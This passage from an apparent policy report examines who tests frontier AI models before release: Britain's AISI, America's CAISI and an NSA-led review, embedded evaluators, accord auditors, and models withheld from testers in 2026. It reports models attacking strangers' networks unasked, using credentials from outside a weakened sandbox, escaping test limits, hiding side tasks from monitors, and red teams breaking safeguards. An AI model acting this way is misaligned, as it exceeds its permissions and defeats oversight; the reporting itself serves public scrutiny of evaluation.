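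A government tester is also not necessarily freer to publish than a private one. AISI has released detailed, sometimes unflattering reports on several companies' models. But CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November 2026, according to the Associated Press, while Irregular, a private evaluator, posted its findings on its own website the month Astra was released. If a government institute cannot publish, a private evaluator that can may be a better source for the public.

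### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* to propose a different arrangement, in which outside evaluators would work inside the AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others to agree. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised his company would match the commitment.

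An embedded evaluator could address several of the problems in the Astra test. By following a model through training, they would have more than three days to learn about it and could see whether a worrying behaviour appears in one checkpoint and disappears in the next. They could also examine how the company uses the model internally. A test just before release may come too late to influence that use. If they attended the meetings where the company weighs its evidence, they would know whether an outside finding had made any difference.

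But an AI company that has voluntarily invited an evaluator can still limit what that person sees or end the arrangement. The Associated Press made this point in November about the independent evaluation firms that Amodei and Altman had been promoting. By contrast, the examiners whom American supervisors have long stationed inside the largest banks have a legal right to see the books, and a bank cannot remove them after an unwelcome report. Evaluators who spend months with the same colleagues may also come to share their assumptions.

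The value of an embedded evaluator will therefore depend on practical details such as who chooses and pays them, which meetings they may attend and whether they can publish without permission. It would help if the company had to give a public reason for ending an appointment early, because the public gets no warning when an evaluator leaves silently.

### The auditors in the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported at the time that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". In November the news agency found that his administration had not said how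 it would monitor their progress.

Unlike a tester, an auditor normally checks whether a company followed its own procedures and whether its records support its claims. For Astra, an auditor could have checked whether the Safety Advisory Group saw AISI's findings before making its recommendation, and compared the system card with the full internal report. Nobody outside OpenAI can do either from the published documents.

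An audit could still give a misleading impression of safety. If a company sets a threshold too high or chooses an easy test, it may follow its own procedures perfectly and release a dangerous model. The auditor would need the technical knowledge to question the test, or a government institute would have to supply that judgement. Financial auditors can apply accounting rules that the company did not write, but AI auditors have no equally settled standard.

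The accord also covers a different group of companies from CAISI's testing agreements. Microsoft had an agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among the five companies whose agreements CAISI had announced by May. An auditor and a government tester may therefore examine different companies, and even when they examine the same one, neither has an obvious duty to share its findings with the other.

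### Does government testing still have a clear role?

Logan Koepke, of the civil rights and technology non-profit Upturn, thinks the new arrangements leave government evaluators with an "unclear mission". He asked in the Associated Press report what role government testing plays if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems and hire outside firms. In practice, a company with limited staff could give embedded evaluators its best access and treat the government's test as a formality.

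The usual argument for government tests in addition to a company's own is that only a state can use classified knowledge. Suppose a model suggests a way round a difficult step in making a chemical weapon. A private chemist may judge the suggestion plausible, but a government specialist might know from a secret programme that it works, or that it failed decades ago. The government could not simply share that information with an AI company or its auditor. An intelligence agency may also know which groups are trying to acquire such weapons and which step is holding them back, so it can tell testers which model abilities would matter most.

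An evaluator that finds a sharp rise in a model's cyber capability can warn the developer and perhaps publish a report. Before the model goes on sale, a government can also prepare its own networks and warn the operators of power stations or hospitals.

This reply supports only part of what the institutes do. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that AISI needed secret information for its simulated supply-chain attacks or its mathematical problems. A private evaluator with the same access and staff could have done both. For this work, the argument for a public institute is its independence from the companies. AISI ran the supply-chain test on models from OpenAI and Anthropic and published the results together, which an evaluator inside one company could not do. AISI also does not have to win business from either company.

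Classified work also has a drawback, because if a government's main contribution is knowledge it cannot reveal, voters have to trust officials much as they now have to trust the companies. Amos Toh, of the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needed executive discretion and secrecy. In his view, this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights, and decisions that affect the public this much should be explained publicly.

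The arrangements could complement each other if someone divided the work among them. Embedded evaluators are well placed to follow a model through training, and auditors to check how the company reached its decision. The institutes could concentrate on classified tests and on published comparisons between companies. The developers do not seem to regard government testers as redundant, since by August 2026 OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

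## How does the United States review models before release, and who controls the results?

The American government can examine an unreleased model in two ways. CAISI tests models under its agreements with five developers, and since the summer of 2026 developers have also been able to submit a model to a review that President Trump ordered on 2 June. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, makes the central decision in the newer review. Developers take part by choice. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither they nor the government has to publish the results or reveal that a review took place.

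### From submission to release

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified cyber benchmark and design a voluntary framework around it. The order leaves most of the details to the agencies.

A developer can start by asking whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on the benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and on a threshold that the director of the NSA sets. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer will probably learn how its model did but has no right to the results.

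If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This may be well before the public can use the model, though many accounts of the order describe the period as 30 days before release. The partners receive early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order does not define them, but elsewhere it mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that should get help from covered models.

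The developer and the government choose the partners together. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, this gives officials a say in which firms get early access. A bank that can use a new model to search its own software for flaws weeks before criminals can use it has an advantage over a bank that has to wait.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to ten banks and power companies on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The government could get access as early as 30 January, two months before the public. But 30 days before the partner release is the maximum, and the developer could offer only three days. The order does not make clear when the 30 days would fall if the developer released the model straight to the public.

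The order also does not require anything to happen when the 30 days are over. The agencies do not have to write a report or recommend safeguards, and the developer does not have to wait for their conclusions. One clause rules out using this part of the order to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials who find something alarming can therefore try to persuade the company, warn the operators of vulnerable systems, or use existing powers under other laws.

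Breaking Defense (2026) argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, because the agency must run its benchmark whether or not they join the framework. This is true of any model that the NSA can download or use as a customer. But the order gives the agency no right to demand a model held only on the developer's own computers, so testing before release still depends on the developer's consent.

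### Which agency does what

| Body | Part in the review |
|---|---|
| NSA, for the Department of War | Helps build the benchmark and framework; its director sets the threshold |
| Treasury | Helps build the benchmark and framework |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for Homeland Security | Helps build the benchmark and framework; its director advises on the threshold |
| National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, both in the White House | Advise on the benchmark, the framework and the threshold |
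| Commerce Department, through the director of NIST | Advises on the benchmark and framework |
| CAISI | The order does not name it |

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes this group as a consortium led by the NSA. The NSA is a sensible choice to lead work on a cyber benchmark because it knows how hostile states break into networks and can test a model against methods that are still secret. But this arrangement gives a minor role to CAISI, which has the government's most experienced testers of frontier models. The order gives CAISI's parent department only an advisory role and does not list it among those the NSA's director must consult on the threshold.

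*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that an earlier draft of the order did not include the commerce secretary in the consultations, so even the advisory role was added late. CAISI seems to do more in practice than the order requires, based on CNA's report of its role in the framework.

### Ninety days, thirty or fourteen

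Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the ceremony, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). He had reportedly received calls from David Sacks, a venture capitalist and his former chief AI adviser, and from other technology industry leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026).

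Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text was nearly identical to a draft Politico had published on 22 May, so "scaled-back" is a slightly misleading description. BGR found only two notable differences. The signed order added the commerce secretary and cut the government's access from 90 days to 30, though some industry officials had wanted 14.

The number of days largely determines what testers can do. Thirty calendar days contain 20 to 22 working days, about the number in the European Union's code of practice. Fourteen calendar days would contain ten working days, enough for the automated tests in AISI's 2024 timetable but not for much manual work. An uplift study could easily take the 90 days in the draft.

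For a developer, though, 90 days is a long time to keep a finished model from its first customers, particularly if a competitor might release a better one in the meantime. The final order was a compromise, considerably closer to what the industry wanted than to the draft. Liz Huston, a White House spokeswoman, told The New York Times that it was a "common-sense approach" that balanced innovation and security, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

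### What a cyber threshold leaves out

Only a model's cyber capabilities determine whether it is covered. A model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers would not meet the definition. Biological misuse is already a concern. On 10 September, the day CBS News reported that the framework was still secret, Anthropic published a report saying that it had shut down several attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

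A threshold for cyber capabilities will often cover models that are dangerous in other ways, because general-purpose models tend to improve in many subjects at once. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating for cyber capabilities and also applied strict safeguards for biology. Once the government has access to a model, the order does not limit it to cyber tests, although a developer could ask for such a limit because the text allows conditions on how officials use the model. CAISI can also examine biological and chemical risks under its own agreements. The models that could still go unreviewed are mainly specialised ones, such as a model built for biological research by a company that has no agreement with CAISI.

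Misbehaviour is harder to fit into the order than biology. A capability benchmark measures whether a model can attack a network, but not whether it would attack a stranger's network without being asked, as Claude Mythos 5 tried to do during AISI's test in July. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in this respect, and the order contains no threshold for it.

The White House Accord of September covers internal controls to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access, as well as controls for biological and chemical threats, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But the companies run those controls themselves.

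Because the threshold is classified, outsiders also cannot tell when it changes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government could widen or narrow its review without public notice or consultation. If the NSA raised the threshold after a developer complained, fewer models would qualify for review, and the public would not know. The government could publish the number of models it has reviewed and the date of each threshold change without revealing any test questions.

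### The framework that outsiders cannot read

The agencies finished the framework on time. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The official gave no details of its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the document. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics and the starting date were also still unknown.

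In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported on 9 September that the administration had largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview of the framework, and that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the document published. A company that has read the rules can plan its release around them, while a smaller competitor has to guess. The disadvantage may be small for now, since the review is voluntary and applies only to the most capable models. It would grow if large customers began to expect a government review before buying a model.

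The order also poses a practical difficulty for developers of open models. It is written for companies that can release a model in stages, first to the government, then to chosen partners and finally to everyone. A developer that publishes its weights can follow this sequence only if no partner leaks them.

The most informative statement about an actual review came from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said in early September that the company had submitted Astra and that the process had been "productive". If the review began only after the meeting planned for 4 August, officials had at most 30 days before OpenAI started releasing the model on 3 September. Altman's remark shows that the framework was in use within about a month of its completion. The government has not said what it found, and "productive" could mean that officials discovered a serious flaw or simply that the meetings went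 well.

Pressure to publish the framework continued through September. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, wrote to the White House to ask for its release. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public had a right to know how the government interpreted the law. Protect Democracy had already sued, and by the middle of the month its lawsuit had produced 132 pages of records, which the group shared with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the framework had been revealed "very partly" and that almost nobody knew what it contained. As of early December, the White House does not appear to have published the full text.

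Marcus also described the framework as a way of deciding which models "can be released", and on that basis accused Trump of regulating AI while claiming to oppose regulation. The text of the order does not support this description, because it explicitly withholds any power to license a release. But his suspicion is hard to dismiss completely while the framework is secret, because outsiders cannot check whether officials present the review to companies as optional or as something closer to an expectation.

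### What CAISI published before it stopped

CAISI used to be the more open part of the system. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found to be behind American models in performance, cost and security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models tested answered 8%. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the evaluation as proof of American leadership and a warning against relying on foreign AI. In the summer of 2026 CAISI assessed two more Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and, with AISI, Kimi K3.

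These findings may well be correct, but they are weak evidence of independence because they also suited a department whose stated aims include competition with China. A report that embarrassed an American company would be better evidence. CAISI did find the weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, but the public learned about them mainly from OpenAI, after it had fixed them. This order is normal in computer security, because publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers.

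In the summer of 2026, the centre stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Members of Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press, which reported in November that publication had not resumed. The halt apparently did not affect general guidance, such as NIST's practices for handling incidents.

Nobody in government has publicly explained the halt. The centre may have stopped publishing because its top post was vacant and no one had the authority or confidence to approve a sensitive report. Its work may also have moved into the classified review, but that is probably not the whole reason, because secrecy about unreleased American models would not explain silence about Chinese models that anybody can download. It is also possible that officials did not want the findings to appear. The reports themselves would help to show which explanation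 is right. If the centre started publishing again soon after it got a permanent director, the vacancy would seem the most likely cause.

### Who runs the centre

CAISI lost two directors in 2026. The administration hired the first in April and fired that person within days. The second resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then. The same person therefore runs both the testing centre and NIST, a large measurement laboratory, and speaks for the Commerce Department in the consultations under the June order.

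The White House became involved in managing the centre in about April, according to reporting by The Information carried by CNA. Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it with him: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. By 12 October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House to work under them. The two former officials who told the Associated Press in November about the informal reporting line to the White House spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked at the centre.

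So the White House helped run CAISI before the centre stopped publishing. The plan to move its senior staff came later, so it cannot have caused the halt. The timing does not show whether Kratsios or Cairncross had anything to do with the halt.

On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has a senior role. The force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring report that it must consult groups including AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and produce a report on risks and opportunities within 120 days. That puts the deadline at about 1 February 2027. It is unclear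 whether the force can give instructions to CAISI or see its unpublished results.

### Political control or greater weight

Critics of these changes fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh, of the Federation of American Scientists, told the Associated Press that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts in such institutions. A director who can lose the job within days has a reason to avoid displeasing the White House. Scientists lower down might also become more cautious without being ordered to, for example by choosing a less awkward model to test or describing a poor result in vaguer language.

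No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. But such evidence is much less likely to emerge now that publication has halted, because outsiders have no reports to compare with what the companies say or what AISI finds.

Other observers think the centre, a small unit in a department with many other concerns, might get more attention and perhaps more money if it were closer to the president. A White House official explained the staff move to The Information by saying that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

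The June order lends some support to this view. It requires the NSA's director to consult the National Cyber Director, Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Kratsios, about the threshold, but not the Commerce Department. If CAISI's senior staff work for Cairncross and Kratsios, the centre's experience with biology, safeguards and the difficulties of testing could inform a decision from which the order's text excludes it. The centre would then have more influence than an independent one whose reports nobody reads.

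Both readings can be right, since the same reporting line could give CAISI's results more influence inside the government and make them less likely to appear outside it. Closeness to the head of government does not by itself explain the silence, because AISI is also due to move into the office that serves the British prime minister, and it was still publishing detailed results about named companies on 1 December. CAISI would be easier to trust if its technical staff could publish on a fixed schedule without White House clearance, withholding only classified details and unfixed flaws. Giving its director a fixed term could also help. Neither change would prevent CAISI from advising the president.

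### How voluntary is the review?

The federal government buys AI systems, and it regulates and sometimes quarrels with the companies that sell them. So a request from the government is different from a request from a university laboratory, even if the law allows the developer to refuse both.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows that refusing the government can put a company's business at risk. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company would not lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A company with this label can lose its contracts with the military and with military suppliers, which may have to stop using its products in their defence work. Anthropic went to court, and the dispute was unresolved when Trump signed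 the order in June.

The dispute was about how the military could use a model, not about testing, and there is no public evidence that officials have threatened a company for declining a review. But the NSA belongs to the department that issued the designation. An unsigned commentary on the site Your AI Reference (2026) described the NSA's review as another way to carry on the dispute, though it offered no proof. A company in Anthropic's position has to consider that possibility. It might submit a model to show that it is a reliable partner, or hold one back because a finding about the model's dangerous abilities could be used against the company.

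The order gives developers some protection by making government access subject to "appropriate" rules on confidentiality, intellectual property, cybersecurity and the risk of disloyal insiders. But under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States. If an official passed on what the NSA had learned, the company could not sue under the order and would have to rely on another law or a separate agreement.

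A developer also has commercial reasons to take part. The order directs CISA to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure get access to cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A company outside the framework can still sell to these customers, but a competitor may find it easier if officials already know its model. The arrangement can therefore put pressure on a company that would prefer to stay out, even if no one threatens it.

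The industry also puts pressure on the government. Industry leaders reportedly helped to stop the first signing, and the final order gave the government a third of the time in the draft. Officials have reason not to offend the largest developers, because the administration regards their technology as essential to its competition with China. A small developer has much less influence and may feel unable to decline the same invitation.

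Outsiders cannot currently judge how voluntary the review is by looking at what happened to companies that declined it, because the government does not have to name the participants and a company that declined has little reason to announce it. Informal requests leave even less of a record than the framework does. The reported American request that developers hold new models back from Britain, for example, is not in the order.

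## What happens when a model is withheld from an institute?

An institute that does not receive a model has no legal power to obtain it. It can negotiate, wait for the release or tell the public. Models have been withheld from AISI twice, in the months after the Bletchley summit and again in the autumn of 2026. Both times AISI tested later models without any change in the law, but in 2026 the developers' own government was reportedly responsible for some of the withholding.

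### The slow start of 2024

In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that the large developers wanted AISI to explain which tests it would run, how long they would take and what would happen if it found a risk. In April Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let AISI test its next models before release. Only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release testing. Anthropic had released its Claude 3 models in March without a pre-release test by AISI.

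Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that testing before release was a good idea but very hard to carry out, and that his company was working with AISI on how to do it. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected that developers could not meet separate demands in every country. He said Meta's main relationship was with the American institute.

Clark's difficulty was practical, and it eased within months. Anthropic gave AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024, and joint tests with the American institute followed that autumn. Clegg had asked which government should come first, and better test methods could not answer that. Nor had the Bletchley statement, which did not specify which governments would test which models, or how early.

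### Mythos 5.1

The table sets out the main events of 2026 and who has confirmed them.

| Date | Event | Who has confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Mythos 5.1 without a test by AISI | Unnamed officials at first; AISI's director later wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access |
| By 3 September | AISI tests GPT-6 Astra before release | OpenAI and the British government |
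| Late September | The White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from Britain | Nobody by name |
| 12 October | AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | The minister for AI |
| By 9 November | AISI tests the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release | Press coverage of the launch |
| By 1 December | AISI tests a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI and AISI |

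AISI had unusually good access to Anthropic's models until September. In April, it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report reprinted in The Indian Express. AISI and the American government tried to break the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their June launch, Quartz reported. Anthropic included AISI's cyber-range tests in its July system card for Claude Opus 5.

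Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but Anthropic offers Mythos 5.1, which has looser limits on biology and cybersecurity work, only to vetted users. About a week after the release, the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 beforehand, although similar American organisations had. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. If Politico was right about Claude 3, it was only the first time since Anthropic began sharing its models.

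AISI missed an important model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the model's overall cyber capabilities as the strongest of any model the company had released. Mythos 5.1 wrote a full working attack on a stripped-down part of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic also found weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor, because it was good at controlling what appeared in its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. AISI had just found something useful about Astra on these subjects.

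Outside testing of Fable 5.1 went ahead without AISI. METR examined the model's ability to do AI research, and three private companies, Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and Gray Swan, attacked its safeguards. Trajectory Labs alone spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. Since Anthropic found time for these testers before the launch, a rushed schedule does not convincingly explain AISI's absence.

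Anthropic does not appear to have said publicly why it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), but its launch announcement suggests a possible reason. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the company wrote that only a set of American organisations could use the model and that it was "co-ordinating with the US government to expand access". The American government thus had some say in who could use the model, although the statement concerned customers and not testers. A restriction on customers cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI had tested Mythos 5 even though that model was also limited to American organisations after a government review, as *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) points out.

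The July tests, in which Mythos 5 attacked strangers on the internet from AISI's systems, could also be part of the reason. Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations afterwards, and it might reasonably have wanted to see AISI's new security controls before handing over a stronger model. But doubts about AISI would not explain why nobody else outside the United States had access. A new or stricter American restriction fits the known facts better, though neither Anthropic nor the American government has confirmed one.

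### What ministers and AISI admitted

The Liberal Democrat leader, Sir Ed Davey, raised the Financial Times report at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Andy Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security but did not mention the missing model. The Cabinet Office said AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

The clearest official statement came from Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, in a letter to the MP Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" at the release that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. He added that AISI talked to the company daily. He confirmed the main fact in the Financial Times report but did not say whether the decision was Anthropic's own.

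In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) told de Zoete that his committee had been trying to meet AISI since July. He said the institute had not replied until that week, and had then proposed a date when Parliament was not sitting. The letter did not mention Mythos 5.1. If the committee had met AISI in the summer, it might have learned about any trouble with access before a newspaper did.

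### The reported White House request

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. According to unnamed sources cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official, also unnamed, told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

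That remark nearly confirms the report, but it is hard to reconcile with AISI's earlier access. AISI and American testers had both worked on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and AISI tested Astra before release while OpenAI was also submitting it to the American review. The policy may be newer than the official implied. It may also have required only that American officials go first, and they may have finished with Astra quickly enough to leave AISI some time before release.

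OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer ITPro's questions before publication. AISI's spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the report, but said the institute continued to work closely with the American government and both companies. It is unclear whether the companies complied. AISI may have received the September models late, or in some cases not at all.

American officials could have sensible reasons to go first. They might find an ability they would prefer to keep secret even from an ally, and each additional tester makes a leak slightly more likely. But going second can leave AISI with too little time to test the model properly. If a developer finishes a model 20 working days before its launch and American officials use 15 of them, AISI has five days left, enough only for automated tests. If the developer launches as soon as the American review ends, AISI has no time to test the model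 before launch.

### How access returned

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, announced that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models", including Gemini 4 Argon. His statement, reported by The Indian Express, did not settle the matter, because Politico's report had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, while Argon is a Google model and Narayan did not list the others. Google had also announced Argon 12 days earlier, so the tests could have started after the model reached its first users.

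Narayan was also cautious about whether the access would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models because of "the conversations we've had". He did not say what Britain had offered or promised in those conversations. Ministers have never confirmed that AISI lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1.

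AISI's study of Mythos 5's behaviour, published on 23 October, gives firmer evidence. The institute also tested Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 for the study, so it had both of the Anthropic models at the centre of the September reports within about two months of the first one's release. The study does not show when AISI received them.

Testing before release had resumed by 9 November, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). AISI, METR and another outside tester, Frontier Design, had tested the underlying model beforehand, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The article gives no details of how long AISI had or which safeguards were on, so this access may have been narrower than before.

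TRT Haber, the Turkish state broadcaster's news site, reported that OpenAI has confirmed AISI also tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Astra took over AISI's hardest cyber range in every run. AISI gave the prime minister the results before it published them on 1 December, about two weeks after the model went on sale. As of early December, AISI was again testing new models from both companies before release, but no published agreement guarantees this for the next model.

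### Why a developer says yes

A developer that shares a model gets skilled testing in return. AISI has about 100 employees, some from the intelligence agencies. In May 2026 the New York Times reported that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested. AISI's red team got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said that companies try to fix the problems it tells them about and report back.

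AISI can also draw on classified knowledge, but an American developer can get such knowledge from CAISI or the NSA. Britain's is therefore valuable mainly where its agencies know something the Americans do not.

A test by AISI also makes a company's claims more believable. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it could tell customers that AISI and the American government were among the testers who had spent thousands of hours on the models, and that none had found a universal jailbreak. A developer with a troublesome model has less to gain from such a test, so voluntary access may fail in the cases where the public would most want one.

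Cooperation also earns goodwill from a government that buys AI systems and could regulate them. That goodwill may matter less in Britain than once seemed likely. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). A company reading that answer would not have expected withholding a model to lead to a new law soon.

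### What refusal costs

Withholding Mythos 5.1 had fairly minor consequences for Anthropic, which faced a few days of critical coverage and a question in Parliament. There is no public sign that it lost a British contract or that ministers threatened it with such a loss. Refusal could have more serious consequences if it strengthened the case for compulsion. On 4 September, before the Mythos 5.1 story broke, the chair of the Commons science committee had already written to ask Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. The letter, which the House of Commons published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), was partly a response to OpenAI's agents escaping their test limits in July.

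The British public loses more when a model is withheld. In April, AISI's test of Mythos Preview let ministers warn companies about the model within about a week of its announcement, through the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026). After the GPT-6.2 Astra result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to disconnect any system that did not need the internet, and said that cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date. If AISI had not had the models to test, officials would have had to rely on the developers' claims or delay their advice.

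A developer that defies Washington could face much more serious consequences. In June the Trump administration imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. A peer told the House of Lords on 16 June that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes. The controls lasted until 30 June, and Mythos 5 then returned only to American organisations that the government had approved.

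A developer that received conflicting requests from London and Washington that September would have remembered this. Refusing AISI risked embarrassing press coverage, while refusing the White House risked the loss of American government contracts, foreign customers and perhaps, for a time, all customers. The White House may not have needed to threaten anyone to get what it requested.

### Why Britain needs two permissions

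AISI can test an unreleased American model only if the developer agrees and the American government does not object. A British minister can improve relations with one of them and still be blocked by the other. A British law requiring access could not fully solve the problem, because an American export control might forbid the company from providing it.

Google DeepMind is based in London, which weakens this dependence a little because its researchers and managers work within reach of British ministers and law. But its parent company, Alphabet, is American, and Google's largest markets and much of its computing equipment are outside Britain. The British government is investing £1.6 billion in the country's own AI capabilities, with £500 million for AI companies and the rest for hardware, but this seems unlikely to produce a rival to OpenAI or Anthropic soon.

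Britain does have some bargaining power. AISI is larger and better funded than CAISI and still publishes reports, while CAISI has stopped. American officials who want a second opinion on a model have few better places to get one. British ministers have also sought other partners. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work on AI security with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She added that this should not weaken the relationship with the United States, whose five largest cloud companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power.

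But these advantages depend on access. AISI's staff became good at testing frontier models by testing them, and other governments were interested in AISI because it had seen Mythos Preview and they had not. If the institute missed several generations of models, its methods would fall behind, and developers would have less reason to let it back in. Missing one model for a few weeks, as in September, does little harm of this kind.

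### What an institute can do without the model

AISI can test a model after its release like any other customer. This works well for testing safeguards, because an attacker would face the same product. It may work badly for measuring dangerous capabilities. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a cyber request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers instead. Anthropic found that the filters intervened so consistently in its cyber evaluations that Fable 5.1 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8. If AISI had tested Fable 5.1 on a cyber range as a paying customer in September, it would mostly have measured Opus 4.8.

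It would also have been too late to influence the launch, as Ticong notes. That matters less for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected organisations could use, than for one released to millions of people on the first day. A developer can also strengthen its filters after release, but anyone who has already obtained dangerous help will still have it.

An institute that estimates a withheld model's abilities from earlier models can be misled, as the Mythos series shows. Anthropic tested the models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. But Mythos 5.1 was more capable than Mythos 5 on the Firefox test. An estimate based on Mythos 5 would therefore have made Mythos 5.1 look worse behaved and less skilled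 than it was.

AISI can test open-weight models without permission and study their internal workings for as long as it likes, which is deeper access than closed developers usually grant. These tests show what any attacker can already do with such models, and they keep the testers in practice. But they give little direct information about the newest closed models, which were still ahead of the open-weight Kimi K3 in cyber capability when AISI and CAISI assessed K3.

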